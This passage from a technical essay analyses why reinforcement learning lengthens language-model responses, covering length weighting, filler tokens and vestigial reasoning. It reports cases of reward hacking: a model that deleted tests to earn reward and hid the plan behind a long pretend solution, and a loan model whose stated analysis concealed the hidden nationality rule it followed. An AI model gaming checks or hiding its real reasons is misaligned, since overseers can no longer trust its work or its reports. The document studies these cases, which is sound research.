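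LUSPO also leaves the clipping unchanged. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) shows that clipping whole responses can distort an update if it accepts responses of some lengths more often than others. GSPO's ratio is an average over tokens, which usually varies more for short responses than for long ones. A fixed clipping range may therefore remove short responses more often, and multiplying the loss by length can't restore them.

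### Why no length weighting meets both demands

Liu and colleagues call an update unbiased if, on average, it follows the gradient of the expected reward. Huang and colleagues object to a weighting that lets longer responses dominate. *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these two reasonable-sounding demands as a dilemma. Dividing by length favours short responses because each of their tokens counts more. Without that division, long responses have the advantage because they contain more tokens.

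A later theorem from the same group rules out any length weighting that is both unbiased and length-invariant. To see the basic conflict, suppose each token in a response of length L has weight c(L). A response's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so following the true gradient for every possible policy requires c(L) to be the same for all lengths. Giving every response the same total weight requires c(L) × L to be constant. Both conditions can hold only if all responses have the same length.

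*VL Norm* (2025) derives a family of length weightings that it calls unbiased, including one with the lowest possible variance. The derivation assumes that gradients from responses of different lengths are noisy measurements of the same true gradient, which would make many weightings unbiased. That assumption is unlikely to hold when length is related to correctness, which is the case that matters for growth in response length.

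Ding and colleagues propose comparing responses of equal length. Their method, EqLen, generates two responses at the same pace. When one ends, it compares that response with an equally long piece of the other, then uses the unfinished text as the start of two new continuations. In tests on Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Next, EqLen beat the strongest alternative by 5.4 percentage points on AIME 2025.

Equal lengths remove the weighting problem, but the method may still favour continuing. An unfinished piece has no answer to check, so it gets the best score among its continuations. If each of two continuations has an independent 50% chance of being correct, the piece earns a reward 75% of the time, while a finished response has only one chance to be correct. Averaging the continuations' scores would avoid this advantage.

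A biased update can still improve a model. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, worked out when dividing by length lowers the expected reward. This can happen only if lengths vary among the correct responses or among the incorrect ones, as they do in the second and third groups above. A difference in average length between correct and incorrect responses is not enough on its own.

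In Schwab's example, a policy has three possible outcomes, each with its own logit. The last column gives the initial rate of change in each outcome's probability when the update divides by length.

| Outcome | Length | Probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 0.1 | +0.0003 |
| Short success | 1 | 0.1 | +0.0014 |
| Long success | 100 | 0.8 | −0.0017 |

The short success gains so much weight that the long one loses probability, and some of that probability goes to failure. In this example, the reversal happens only if the long success is more than about 33 times as long as the short one. With natural gradient ascent and full control over each outcome's probability, this kind of update never lowers the success rate when each outcome always succeeds or always fails, but a language model's shared parameters don't allow such control. In another of Schwab's simulations, the length-normalised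 policy did worse at first but later overtook the unnormalised one, so an unbiased update isn't always the best choice for a whole training run.

### Size-biased operators in evolution

The nearest equivalent in genetic programming is an operator with a size bias, such as a mutation that removes three nodes on average and inserts five. This makes the second term of Price's theorem positive, so if every child comes from this mutation, programs grow by an average of two nodes per generation even when selection ignores fitness. The division in GRPO instead changes the weight of each response in the update, so its effects cancel on average if the scores are random.

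One can find a size-biased operator by comparing the average sizes of the pieces it removes and inserts, and then replace it. This won't prevent most bloat, because programs also bloat under symmetric crossover, which has no size bias.

A length preference in the loss function is easier to deal with. Before training starts, a developer can make up a few groups of responses, calculate how each would change the end token's logit, and choose the divisor accordingly. Changing the divisor may take only one line of code. But the change removes only the growth that the old divisor caused. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, responses still got longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising.

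## Whether reasoning grows when the verifier ignores length

In training runs where the verifier ignores length, responses have sometimes grown, sometimes shrunk and sometimes stayed about the same length. The result seems to depend on the questions, the starting model, the token limit and the loss.

### Interpretations of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's length curve

In the best-known run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, responses lengthened steadily as accuracy rose. DeepSeek called the length "thinking time". *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* quotes DeepSeek describing the increase as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation" and crediting it with helping the model reflect and explore alternative solutions.

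In 2025, researchers often took the growth in length as a sign of advanced reasoning, as Liu and colleagues noted. They objected that GRPO's loss could account for some of it. In their own experiment on a Llama model, accuracy and length rose together under GRPO. They warned that this "double-increase" could make people think long reasoning had emerged, even if the growth came from the loss.

R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose over the same training steps. Writing more may have made the model more accurate, the update may have favoured length for other reasons, or both. Separating these explanations would require a second training run of the same model with its response length held down.

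### Runs in which responses got shorter

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B to write short Python programs. The reward was the share of unit tests that the program passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no code block. Median response length fell in both models, while their scores on held-out problems rose from 0.49 and 0.61 to about 0.90.

The token limit is a likely explanation. Early in training, the models wrote long and sometimes repetitive reasoning, with many paragraphs beginning "Wait" or "Alternatively", and some responses reached the limit of 4,096 tokens before giving an answer. A response without a program scored −0.25, lower than the 0 for a program that crashed, so the longest responses tended to get the lowest scores. The study didn't measure how often responses ran out of tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from finishing within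 the limit rather than from better programming.

Length fell similarly when the researchers reversed all the test results for a random 10% of groups. Leaving aside the format penalty, which they did not reverse, this noise reduces each advantage to 80% of its original value on average. The length mass should shrink by the same factor and keep its sign, so the formula predicts similar curves.

Han and colleagues used the same token limit in their GRPO run on Phi-4-mini, and responses grew. Correct responses in their experiments averaged about 30% of the limit, which left plenty of room for growth.

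*Learning What to Change* (2026) describes training Qwen3.8-27B as an agent for educational tasks, using GRPO and a reward with partial credit. Over 250 updates, the success rate in training rose from 45% to 95%, and the average turn shrank from 738 to 308 tokens. The total token count for a task may have fallen by less if the agent took more turns.

With the same model and loss, responses can grow or shrink depending on the training questions. In the GSPO runs of *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses shrank when it trained only on ViRL39K, a set of questions on science, charts and diagrams, but grew when the researchers added the harder mathematics questions of DAPO-MATH-17K. The paper attributes the growth to the more complex reasoning these questions need, which makes longer answers more likely to earn the reward.

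The change in direction hardly affected the scores. With GSPO, the model averaged 43.6% on six visual reasoning tests whether it had trained on ViRL39K alone or on both datasets. The added questions were text-only (each came with a blank image), so longer reasoning may have helped on mathematics that these tests don't cover.

The table summarises the main runs. A dash means that no token limit is listed.

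| Model | Reward | Loss | Token limit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Answer, format | Sample-level | – | Rose |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answer | Sample-level | – | Rose, even as reward levelled off |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answer | Dr. GRPO | – | Rose, then levelled off |
| Phi-4-mini | Answer | Token-level | 4,096 | Rose |
| Ring-Zero, 1 trillion parameters | Answer, format | Token-level | 4,000 to 64,000 | Rose |
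| Ring-Zero, 104 billion parameters | Answer, format | Token-level | – | Rose |
| Ring-Zero, 104 billion parameters | Answer, format | Sample-level | – | Flat |
| Qwen3 8B, GLM4 9B | Unit tests, format | Sample-level | 4,096 | Fell |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ViRL39K | Answer, format, overlong penalty | GSPO | 4,096 | Fell |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both datasets | Answer, format, overlong penalty | GSPO | 4,096 | Rose |
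| Qwen3.8-27B agent | Partial credit | GRPO | – | Fell |

The overlong penalty for Qwen2.5-VL-7B began at 3,584 tokens.

### Ring-Zero's experiments

Tang and colleagues examined length more closely than most researchers have. They trained two base models, one with 1 trillion parameters and one with 104 billion. Each model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a response earned one point for a correct answer and another for the required format.

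The first stage of training used a token-level loss to encourage longer responses, because base models tend to write short ones. The token limit started at 4,000 and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. In the larger model, reward and length rose steadily for 2,800 steps and kept rising after a switch to new, harder questions. The token limit affected part of this trend, since no response in the first 800 steps could be longer than 4,000 tokens.

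Tang and colleagues used the smaller model for controlled comparisons. Its responses grew under the token-level loss and stayed flat under the sample-level loss. They also compared training algorithms. CISPO and DAPO, two variants of GRPO that strengthen rare tokens, raised both reward and length faster than GRPO did, but less stably. GSPO produced little growth. The faster rise in both reward and length suggests that some of the early growth was useful.

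In another comparison, responses were nearly twice as long with a 32,000-token limit as with a 16,000-token limit, but the reward was only marginally higher. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model "blindly fills the available context window".

A simpler explanation for part of this difference is that the verifier normally marks an unfinished response as wrong. Suppose the model writes six responses to a question: two wrong ones of 6,000 tokens, two right ones of 12,000 and two right ones of 20,000. With the larger limit, the right responses are 10,000 tokens longer on average than the wrong ones. With the smaller limit of 16,000 tokens, the two longest responses are cut off and count as wrong, which reduces the gap to 1,000. The smaller limit therefore weakens the push toward longer responses, even though the model is the same. This doesn't explain why the extra length earned so little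 reward.

The format rule also mattered. One version required tags around the reasoning but did not require the response to stop after the answer. Length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the researchers found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answers. They prevented this runaway growth by requiring the answer to have its own tags, followed immediately by the end token, and by giving no credit to responses that did not stop properly.

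The garbled text earned no extra reward, although Tang and colleagues describe it as the model exploiting a loose rule. The rule gave a response that never stopped the same score as one that did. A response that runs to the limit contains no end token, so when it is correct, training reinforces continuing after the answer and has no example of stopping to reinforce. Once nearly all responses run to the limit, right and wrong ones have the same length and the length mass is close to zero. Training then does little to make the model stop again. This could explain why the problem persisted, but not how it began.

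Finally, Tang and colleagues tracked simple questions that the model answered correctly on its first attempt. Its answers to these questions kept getting longer during training, a pattern the researchers called "length inertia".

### Longer output as a safer way to earn reward

Tang and colleagues attribute length inertia to the model learning a "lazy shortcut", in which writing more tokens is a safer way to collect high cumulative rewards. They say this happens because the token-level loss gives more credit to longer sequences.

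But the reward doesn't accumulate over tokens. A response can receive at most two points, whether it has 500 tokens or 50,000. The token-level loss does give long responses more weight in the update, but this also means it discourages long incorrect responses more strongly. According to the length-mass result, GRPO pushes toward longer output only when the correct responses in a group are longer on average than the incorrect ones.

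The two accounts are compatible if longer attempts at hard questions succeed more often. Writing more is then safer in the ordinary sense that it raises the chance of a correct answer. This does not explain why answers also lengthen on questions the model can already solve.

A question whose 16 responses are all correct and properly formatted has no effect on the update, so any growth in its answers must come from training on other questions. But a question the model answers correctly on the first attempt can still affect the update, because other responses in the group may be wrong. At 90% accuracy, a group of 16 contains at least one wrong response about 81% of the time.

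Such groups can have a surprisingly large effect. When one response in 16 is wrong, the length mass is 3.9 times the gap in average length between right and wrong responses, compared with 8 times when half are wrong. If the occasional wrong responses are short and hasty, easy questions alone could make responses longer.

The set of questions may also have changed. If the researchers selected newly solved questions in each batch, the set would have included harder ones as the model improved. For example, the model might at first solve only questions that take 500 tokens, and later also solve an equal number that take 1,500. The average would double to 1,000 tokens without any individual answer getting longer. Measuring answer length on a fixed set of questions would rule this out.

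### Spread from hard questions to easy ones

A model uses the same weights for hard and easy questions, so a habit of checking its work that it learns on hard questions can carry over to easy ones. A small calculation shows how few hard questions this might take.

In this example, the earlier policy adds another check with probability q each time it reaches an answer, and one question in ten is hard. On hard questions, the first answer is right 30% of the time, and each check repairs a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoils a right one 2% of the time. On easy questions, the first answer is always right. Each check spoils a right answer 1% of the time, and each later check has an 80% chance of repairing a spoiled answer.

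| q | Average number of checks | Accuracy on hard questions | Accuracy on easy questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 41.0% | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 54.2% | 99.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% |

Checking slightly lowers accuracy on nine questions out of ten, but overall accuracy improves. An update that follows the average reward would therefore keep raising q, and answers to easy questions would gain as many checks as answers to hard ones.

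The outcome also depends on the model's initial q. If only one question in 20 is hard, the first few checks lose more on easy questions than they gain on hard ones. A model that starts with q below about 0.26 would then learn to stop checking, while one that starts above it would learn to check more. Training on the same questions with the same verifier can therefore shorten one model's responses and lengthen another's.

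Real mathematics data can easily contain enough hard questions for this. In the data Tang and colleagues examined, the model could solve 67.6% of the problems within 4,000 tokens. It needed more tokens for the other third or so, or could not solve them at all.

Evidence also suggests that changes in response length carry over between tasks. After training on educational tasks, the agent in *Learning What to Change* used 17% to 39% fewer tokens on seven of eight benchmarks that it had not trained on, without losing ability. In Yin and colleagues' work, training with verifiers also shortened models' responses to open-ended instructions, although the verifiers never scored such responses. Responses became shorter in both cases, but increases in length could carry over through shared weights in the same way.

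A model can learn to write at different lengths when its prompt indicates which to use, even though the same weights handle every prompt. In their third stage of training, Tang and colleagues sorted questions into three levels of difficulty, each with its own system prompt and token limit. On the same mathematics tests, the resulting model averaged 2,353, 8,085 or 20,817 tokens, depending on the system prompt. But the token limits enforced these differences during training, so the result doesn't show that a correctness reward alone would teach a model to match its length to the difficulty.

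The spread explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't confirm it for Ring-Zero. A direct test would hold out a fixed set of easy questions and measure the length of the model's answers to them, first while it trains only on hard questions and then while it trains only on other easy ones. If length spreads from hard questions, the answers should grow in the first case but not the second.

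### Opposite results from the same weighting

Dr. GRPO and Ring-Zero's first-stage loss both weight every token in a group equally, apart from its advantage. Liu and colleagues found that this weighting restrained growth, but Tang and colleagues found that it caused growth.

The two experiments differ in many other ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ling-2.5-flash, 104 billion parameters |
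| Questions | MATH | Easily verified problems, then harder ones |
| Reward | Correct answer | Correct answer and format |
| Change tested | Division by length and by standard deviation | Division by length |
| Clipping | Stops some tokens' gradients | Limits tokens' weights but keeps their gradients |
| KL penalty | None | 0.0001 |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is still that the longest responses were mostly failed attempts in the small model and correct solutions in the large one.

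Failed attempts can get very long. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes a run in which a 4-billion-parameter model's correct responses averaged less than about 4,000 tokens, while its incorrect ones mostly averaged between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The reward in that run penalised length only in correct responses, and the model also learned from a teacher model's guidance, so ordinary verifier training may produce a smaller gap.

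The averages also combine all questions. Hard questions tend to have both more failures and longer responses, so incorrect responses can be longer overall even if correct ones are longer within each group. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to test both losses in both setups and record the lengths of correct and incorrect responses to each question.

### Conditions for growth, and which growth is bloat

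Responses are most likely to grow longer when a model starts with short ones, has room below the token limit and trains on questions where longer attempts succeed more often. Ring-Zero's first stage probably met all three conditions. The responses must also vary in length, because otherwise the scores can't favour the longer ones.

In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that the standard deviation of response length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens when they trained with correct labels, but fell to between 400 and 650 when the labels came from a majority vote among the model's own answers. Training on unreliable labels may therefore also remove the variation that later growth in length would depend on.

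Response length should stay roughly constant when right and wrong responses are about equally long, or when nearly all responses to each question score the same. Even then, the loss or training on other questions can change it. Responses are likely to get shorter when a model starts out long-winded, when many responses reach the token limit, or when the questions need little reasoning. They can also become too short, as they did under ordinary GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*.

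These conditions are tentative because most of the runs differ in several ways, and only a few comparisons, such as the one between the two GSPO datasets, changed a single factor.

The Field Guide's definition of bloat, applied to responses instead of programs, clearly covers Ring-Zero's garbled text, which made responses much longer without raising the reward. It also covers most of the extra length under the 32,000-token limit, since the reward rose only slightly. It doesn't cover R1-Zero's growth as a whole, because accuracy rose so much, though some of the added text may have been useless.

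Ring-Zero's first stage was probably another mixture. Tang and colleagues retrained the base model on the shortest correct solutions from this stage, after the model had removed passages it labeled redundant. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, which suggests that some of the original length was unnecessary. However, the retraining also left out incorrect solutions, which could explain part of the gain.

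The same extra length can improve accuracy much more on one test than on another. With the prompt for the hardest questions, the third-stage model used about 12,700 more tokens on average than with the prompt for medium ones. Accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.4% on AIME 2026, but from 74.1% to 78.4% on a February 2026 test from HMMT, another mathematics competition.

Growth on easy questions is harder to classify. In genetic programming, a branch that helps with only three of 21 fitness cases still counts as useful code. By the same standard, a checking habit that helps on hard questions isn't bloat, even though it wastes tokens on easy ones. If the habit keeps growing after more checking no longer helps on hard questions, the further growth is bloat.

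## Filler tokens reinforced alongside useful ones

GRPO gives every token in a correct response the same positive advantage, even those that contributed nothing to the answer. A single update can therefore reinforce useless text along with useful text, much as useless genes and inactive code sometimes spread by hitchhiking. Over many updates this effect mostly cancels out, because the same phrases also appear in incorrect responses, where training makes them less probable.

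### Hitchhiking in genes and programs

In genetics, hitchhiking occurs when a neutral or slightly harmful gene variant spreads because it lies close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome. Selection acts on whole organisms, so the descendants of a successful organism tend to inherit both variants. Recombination, which mixes the chromosomes inherited from two parents, can separate the pair but rarely does when they are close together. If it separates them in 1% of offspring, a line of descent has about a 37% chance of keeping them together for 100 generations.

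Genetic algorithms, which usually evolve strings of fixed length, have the same problem. Poor pieces of a string spread because they are next to very good ones. Researchers added artificial inactive segments partly to prevent this, since crossover then had more places to cut between a good piece and its neighbours.

Walter Tackett proposed one of the earliest explanations of bloat, called hitchhiking, in which inactive code becomes abundant because it sits next to code that works. Altenberg had suggested that programs could grow even without selection, because the smallest ones can gain code but have almost none to lose. Tackett rejected this because growth in his experiments, described earlier, depended on selection.

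These results fit hitchhiking, but they also fit any other theory in which selection drives growth. Hitchhiking explains how useless code can spread once it exists, but not why programs with a lot of it should keep outbreeding programs with little, since a short program can carry the same useful piece. Sustained growth needs another cause, such as protection against crossover.

### The average push on a neutral phrase

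Suppose that at some point in a response the model writes a filler phrase with probability p and otherwise goes straight on. Let f be 1 if it writes the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. A response with advantage A then changes the phrase's logit in proportion to

A × (f − p)

Writing the phrase in a good response raises the logit, and leaving it out of a good response lowers it. In a bad response the effects are reversed. The average of f is p, so the average of f − p is zero. If the phrase has no effect on the reward and no correlation with it, f and A are independent (for a right-or-wrong score, no correlation implies independence). The average of their product is then the product of their averages:

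average of A × (f − p) = average of A × average of (f − p) = 0

The expected gradient for a phrase equals the covariance between the phrase and the advantage, just as length mass depends on the covariance between length and score. The expected gradient for a neutral phrase is therefore zero.

A single group can still push a phrase's probability strongly up or down. Suppose a group has eight responses, four correct with an advantage of +1 and four incorrect with −1, and the model uses a phrase half the time. If three correct responses and one incorrect response contain the phrase, the total push is 3 − 1 = +2. Chance alone produces a push of +2 or more in about one group in seven. Over many groups, the push has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(8 × 0.25), or about 1.4.

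By contrast, a useful phrase that appears in 60% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones gets an average push of 0.8 per group. This is less than the noise, so over a few updates the phrase can look like a neutral one. The difference is clear after 100 groups, when the useful phrase's total push is about 80 and the neutral phrase's is about 0, each give or take 14.

The neutral phrase's logit follows a random walk, which slows down as the phrase becomes very common or very rare. When the phrase has a 99% probability, all eight responses contain it in 92% of groups, and those groups don't change its logit. Chance can therefore make a phrase nearly universal or nearly eliminate it, and either state can last a long time. This may be why the models that Zhao and colleagues trained settled on one kind of quotation mark. But chance weakens neutral phrases as often as it strengthens them,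 so it doesn't favour longer responses by itself.

### Fresh samples in place of recombination

Crossover can give a child program a useful piece of code without the useless piece beside it. Language-model training has no crossover, but the policy samples each response separately. If it uses a phrase half the time, about half of the next group of responses will lack the phrase, even among solutions that use the same method. Each group is like a small randomised trial of the phrase and separates filler from useful text far more often than recombination separates neighbouring genes.

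The trial stops working once nearly every response contains the phrase, because almost no responses without it are left for comparison. Crossover in genetic algorithms has a similar limit. When every string in the population carries the same useless piece, exchanging pieces between strings can't remove it, so removal requires mutation.

### What tips the balance

Filler can spread when it shares a cause with success. This is the way of spreading that most resembles hitchhiking. Suppose half of a model's responses are careful, with 80% of them correct, and half are hasty, with 40% correct. The phrase "let me think" appears in 90% of careful responses and 10% of hasty ones, but doesn't make either kind more accurate. It still appears in 63% of correct responses and only 30% of incorrect ones. As training makes the careful style more common, the phrase spreads from half of all responses towards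 90%, even if its probability within each style stays the same.

Clipping may also favour phrases that are already common. Shao and colleagues proposed this bias to explain why random rewards improved accuracy. Chen et al. doubt that explanation, but the bias could preserve filler even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

Dividing the loss by response length can encourage or discourage filler when correct and incorrect responses differ in length. Suppose a filler passage adds 100 tokens and the model uses it half the time. If correct responses otherwise have 300 tokens and incorrect ones 700, the division discourages the filler, because the extra tokens reduce the weight of the short correct responses more than that of the long incorrect ones. If the lengths are swapped, the division encourages the filler by the same amount.

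Because a model uses shared parameters across contexts, a habit rewarded in one context can spread to others where it isn't rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. The reward directly reinforced the goblin metaphors in the Nerdy personality, but elsewhere they came closer to being filler reinforced alongside useful tokens.

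### Vestigial reasoning

If training on average neither encourages nor discourages useless text, it also doesn't discourage text that has stopped being useful. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) compares such text to vestigial organs, which remain in a species after losing their function. Unlike a hitchhiker, this text was once useful. A model may at first need written reasoning to reach the right answer, so training reinforces the reasoning. If the model later learns to reach the answer directly, the reasoning no longer affects the score, but the model keeps writing it.

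Biddulph's main evidence comes from an experiment by Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to analyse a loan application and then recommend approval or rejection. The reward followed a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases.

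Nationality never appeared as a reason in the analyses. It came up in 43.9% of cases, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the application. One 65-year-old applicant's expenses were $1,090 above income. The model's analysis treated this deficit as a minor concern when the applicant was Canadian and as a high risk when the applicant was American.

Biddulph predicted that the trained model would no longer need the analysis. Arditi tested this by forcing it to answer immediately:

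| Condition | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| With analysis | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

The model mostly kept its answers without the analysis, and Biddulph attributes the drop in scores to the unfamiliar format. But choosing at random would be right about half the time if the two nationalities were equally common. We would expect the lower scores if the model could identify the answer in 47% or 63% of cases and chose at random in the rest, so the analysis may still have helped it answer.

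Another test by Arditi and colleagues complicates the idea that the analysis is vestigial. They took 1,200 responses whose analysis did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and left the analysis unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the analysis rather than the rule. When they kept only the first half of the analysis and let the model write the rest, 37% stayed the same.

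The model can therefore often answer without the analysis, but it relies on the analysis when there is one. An analysis that ends with doubts about repayment already contains the decision, which the model can easily copy. An intron's content, by contrast, doesn't affect the output. Both tests also gave the model inputs unlike those it had trained on, so either result is a poor guide to what it does normally.

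Biddulph also uses the idea to explain an unusually long piece of reasoning. In an OpenAI experiment, a model could get reward on programming tasks by deleting the tests. When the reward depended only on the outcome, the model stated this plan briefly and carried it out. When training also penalised it for stating the plan, it wrote a long attempt at a real solution and then deleted the tests.

Biddulph speculates that the model's first successful deletions came at the end of failed attempts, so training reinforced the attempts along with the deletions, and that the penalty then kept the model from learning the shorter route of announcing the plan at once. The penalty depended on what the reasoning said, so this isn't a clean case of neutral text.

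### Training with and without reasoning

Forcing a trained model to answer in an unfamiliar way can make its reasoning look more necessary than it is. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, avoided this by training separate models to answer directly. They used Qwen2.5-3B and 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and matrix manipulation.

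They first measured how much the reasoning influenced the answer by cutting each trace off at successive points and comparing the probability of the model's final answer at each point with its probability after the full trace. If the two were already close near the beginning, the rest of the reasoning had little influence. The measured influence fell during reinforcement learning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 18 it ended below 0.1. They also measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

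On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models trained to answer directly finished about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than those trained to reason. On the other tasks, the reasoning models were 18 points more accurate. The first result is better evidence of unnecessary reasoning than the loan experiment, because the direct models were tested in the format they had trained in.

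It is weaker evidence that hitchhiking makes responses longer. In the same study, reasoning that lengthened more during training also tended to gain influence and clarity. If most of the added text had been filler after the answer was settled, the influence measure should have fallen. But filler before the decisive step would raise it, because the measure averages over every position in the trace, including the filler.

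The influence of reasoning at the end of training also correlated with its influence at the start (rank correlation 0.40). On eight tasks where this influence had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. The influence then ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations. So the idle reasoning depended partly on the model's starting habits and was not an unavoidable result of giving one score to the whole response.

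Adding the influence measure to the reward also made the reasoning have more effect on the answer, with about the same accuracy. Reasoning that has no effect is then no longer neutral, because it misses the extra reward. But filler before the decisive step could still earn that reward, because it also raises the measure.

### Gibberish that spreads through success

*CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, describes how gibberish spread during training. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer at first, but it could increase again later when training reinforced some successful responses that contained it. This was a particular problem in software engineering tasks, where a response can include up to 128 turns.

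The developers dealt with it by discarding any response that contained a rare token to which the model had given a probability below about one in a million. The increase stopped, which supports their explanation, since the filter removes only the updates that would reinforce gibberish. But *CWM* mentions this only briefly and gives no measurements.

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) used a similar filter and describes short bursts of random tokens unrelated to the text before them. The text after them mostly continued as if they were not there. According to the report, these bursts are likely to reinforce themselves by appearing in rewarded responses. The model was unusually uncertain at these points but still gave sensible tokens much of the probability, so the gibberish seems to have started as an unlucky draw.

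A neutral token can catch on even though it gets no reinforcement on average, because its first appearance is usually rewarded when most responses are correct. In a group of ten with nine correct responses, each correct one has an advantage of about +0.33 and the incorrect one has −3. A harmless burst of gibberish that occurs once therefore has a 90% chance of being slightly reinforced and a 10% chance of being discouraged nine times as strongly. A rare habit can grow for a while before it appears in an incorrect response, and this becomes more likely as the model improves.

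*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports experiments designed to produce gibberish. The researchers used GRPO to train small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on grade-school mathematics. They used a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, and a bonus for varied output. Strange tokens became more frequent while accuracy rose or stayed the same. Few or no strange tokens appeared with a lower temperature or without the bonus.

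The steps needed for the answer remained readable between the strange tokens, which the models seemed to ignore. In a longer run on about 64,000 problems, without the bonus, some gibberish remained even when the researchers returned the temperature to 1. By then the model had learned to produce it, so noisy sampling was no longer the only cause. But high temperature also damages final answers, so these runs are not a realistic model of ordinary training.

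In other runs, the researchers rewarded the models for moving away from the reference model. One correct answer from these runs ended with hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. This filler raised the reward directly, so it could have been reinforced even without appearing alongside useful tokens.

### Length penalties and useful oddities

Readers of Biddulph's post objected that a length penalty would probably remove most vestigial reasoning, and Biddulph agreed. The derivation supports them, because a phrase that lowers the reward even slightly is no longer neutral. If a filler phrase lowers the reward by 0.01 in the group of eight responses above, its average push becomes about −0.04 per group. This is small compared with the random variation of 1.4, but it adds up steadily and matches the typical size of the random drift after about 1,250 groups.

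A token limit can have a similar effect, because a response cut off by the limit usually scores zero. Biddulph noticed that OpenAI's test-deleting model had begun to omit words such as "the" and "is", and suggested this was because overlong responses had sometimes failed. But a token limit can evidently remove small words without removing larger habits, since the same model kept making long, pointless attempts at a solution.

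Another objection is that odd tokens may be useful. Filler can give a model room for computation, and Baherwani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could use it to satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task. Tokens that first appear by accident could also become useful later, for example as a signal to try a different approach. But the filler preferences that Qwen3-235B developed when Baherwani and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning look more like drift, since they brought no lasting benefit.

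Repeating a training run with different random seeds can help tell these explanations apart. If the tokens spread only by chance, each run should settle on different ones. In the high-temperature experiments, tokens such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared in several independent runs, so chance alone does not explain them. They may be useful, or the starting model may give them more probability than other odd tokens. Replacing them with ordinary words and checking whether accuracy falls would help show whether they are useful.

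### Credit for each step

Finer credit would let training treat filler differently from the step that solved the problem. A value model predicts the final score from the text so far, and training can credit each part of a response with the change in that prediction. In a correct response, this might look as follows:

| Part of the response | Predicted success before | Predicted success after | Credit from the value model | Credit from GRPO |
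|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key step | 50% | 90% | +0.4 | +1 |
| Filler | 90% | 90% | 0 | +1 |
| Final answer | 90% | 100% | +0.1 | +1 |

Filler in an incorrect response would also get about zero credit. A good value model therefore removes the random pushes on filler, so the habit can no longer take hold by chance. This doesn't make the language model stop writing filler, because the average push was already zero. PPO uses a value model, but with a common setting it credits each token with the final score minus the value model's prediction just before that token, which would still give the filler +0.1 here.

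A poor value model can be worse than none. For example, it might learn that filler usually accompanies careful work, and raise its prediction from 90% to 95% whenever filler appears. The filler then gets 0.05 of extra credit each time, and the next step loses the same amount. Filler would spread steadily, even though it never increased the final reward.

Process reward models score each step of the reasoning. If training adds up the scores, twenty trivial correct steps get twice the reward of ten, so the sum directly favours length. Han and colleagues also criticise these models because developers have to train them separately and policies can learn to exploit them.

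Their own method, Cliff, uses an existing language model as a teacher. The teacher solves the problem, and if a verifier accepts its solution, it looks for the first mistake in each incorrect response. If the teacher's own solution is wrong, training falls back on ordinary GRPO. A token's advantage depends on where it stands:

- in a correct response: A₊ − b
- in an incorrect response, before the first mistake: λA₊ − b
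- in an incorrect response, from the first mistake on: A₋ − b

Here A₊ and A₋ are the usual GRPO advantages for correct and incorrect responses. The setting λ controls how much credit sound early reasoning gets when the response later fails, and b makes the advantages average zero over all tokens. The main experiments use λ = 0. A response that reaches the token limit counts as wrong from its first token, because the teacher might otherwise find no mistake in a long, unfinished response.

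To check the teachers, Han and colleagues asked people to mark the first mistake in 50 incorrect solutions. When the strongest teacher used its own solution as a reference, the mistake it picked was on average 1.2 sentences away from the one they marked. The next table gives average accuracy in percent with this teacher. For the third column, the teacher judged only whether the whole response was correct.

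| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with teacher's verdicts | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
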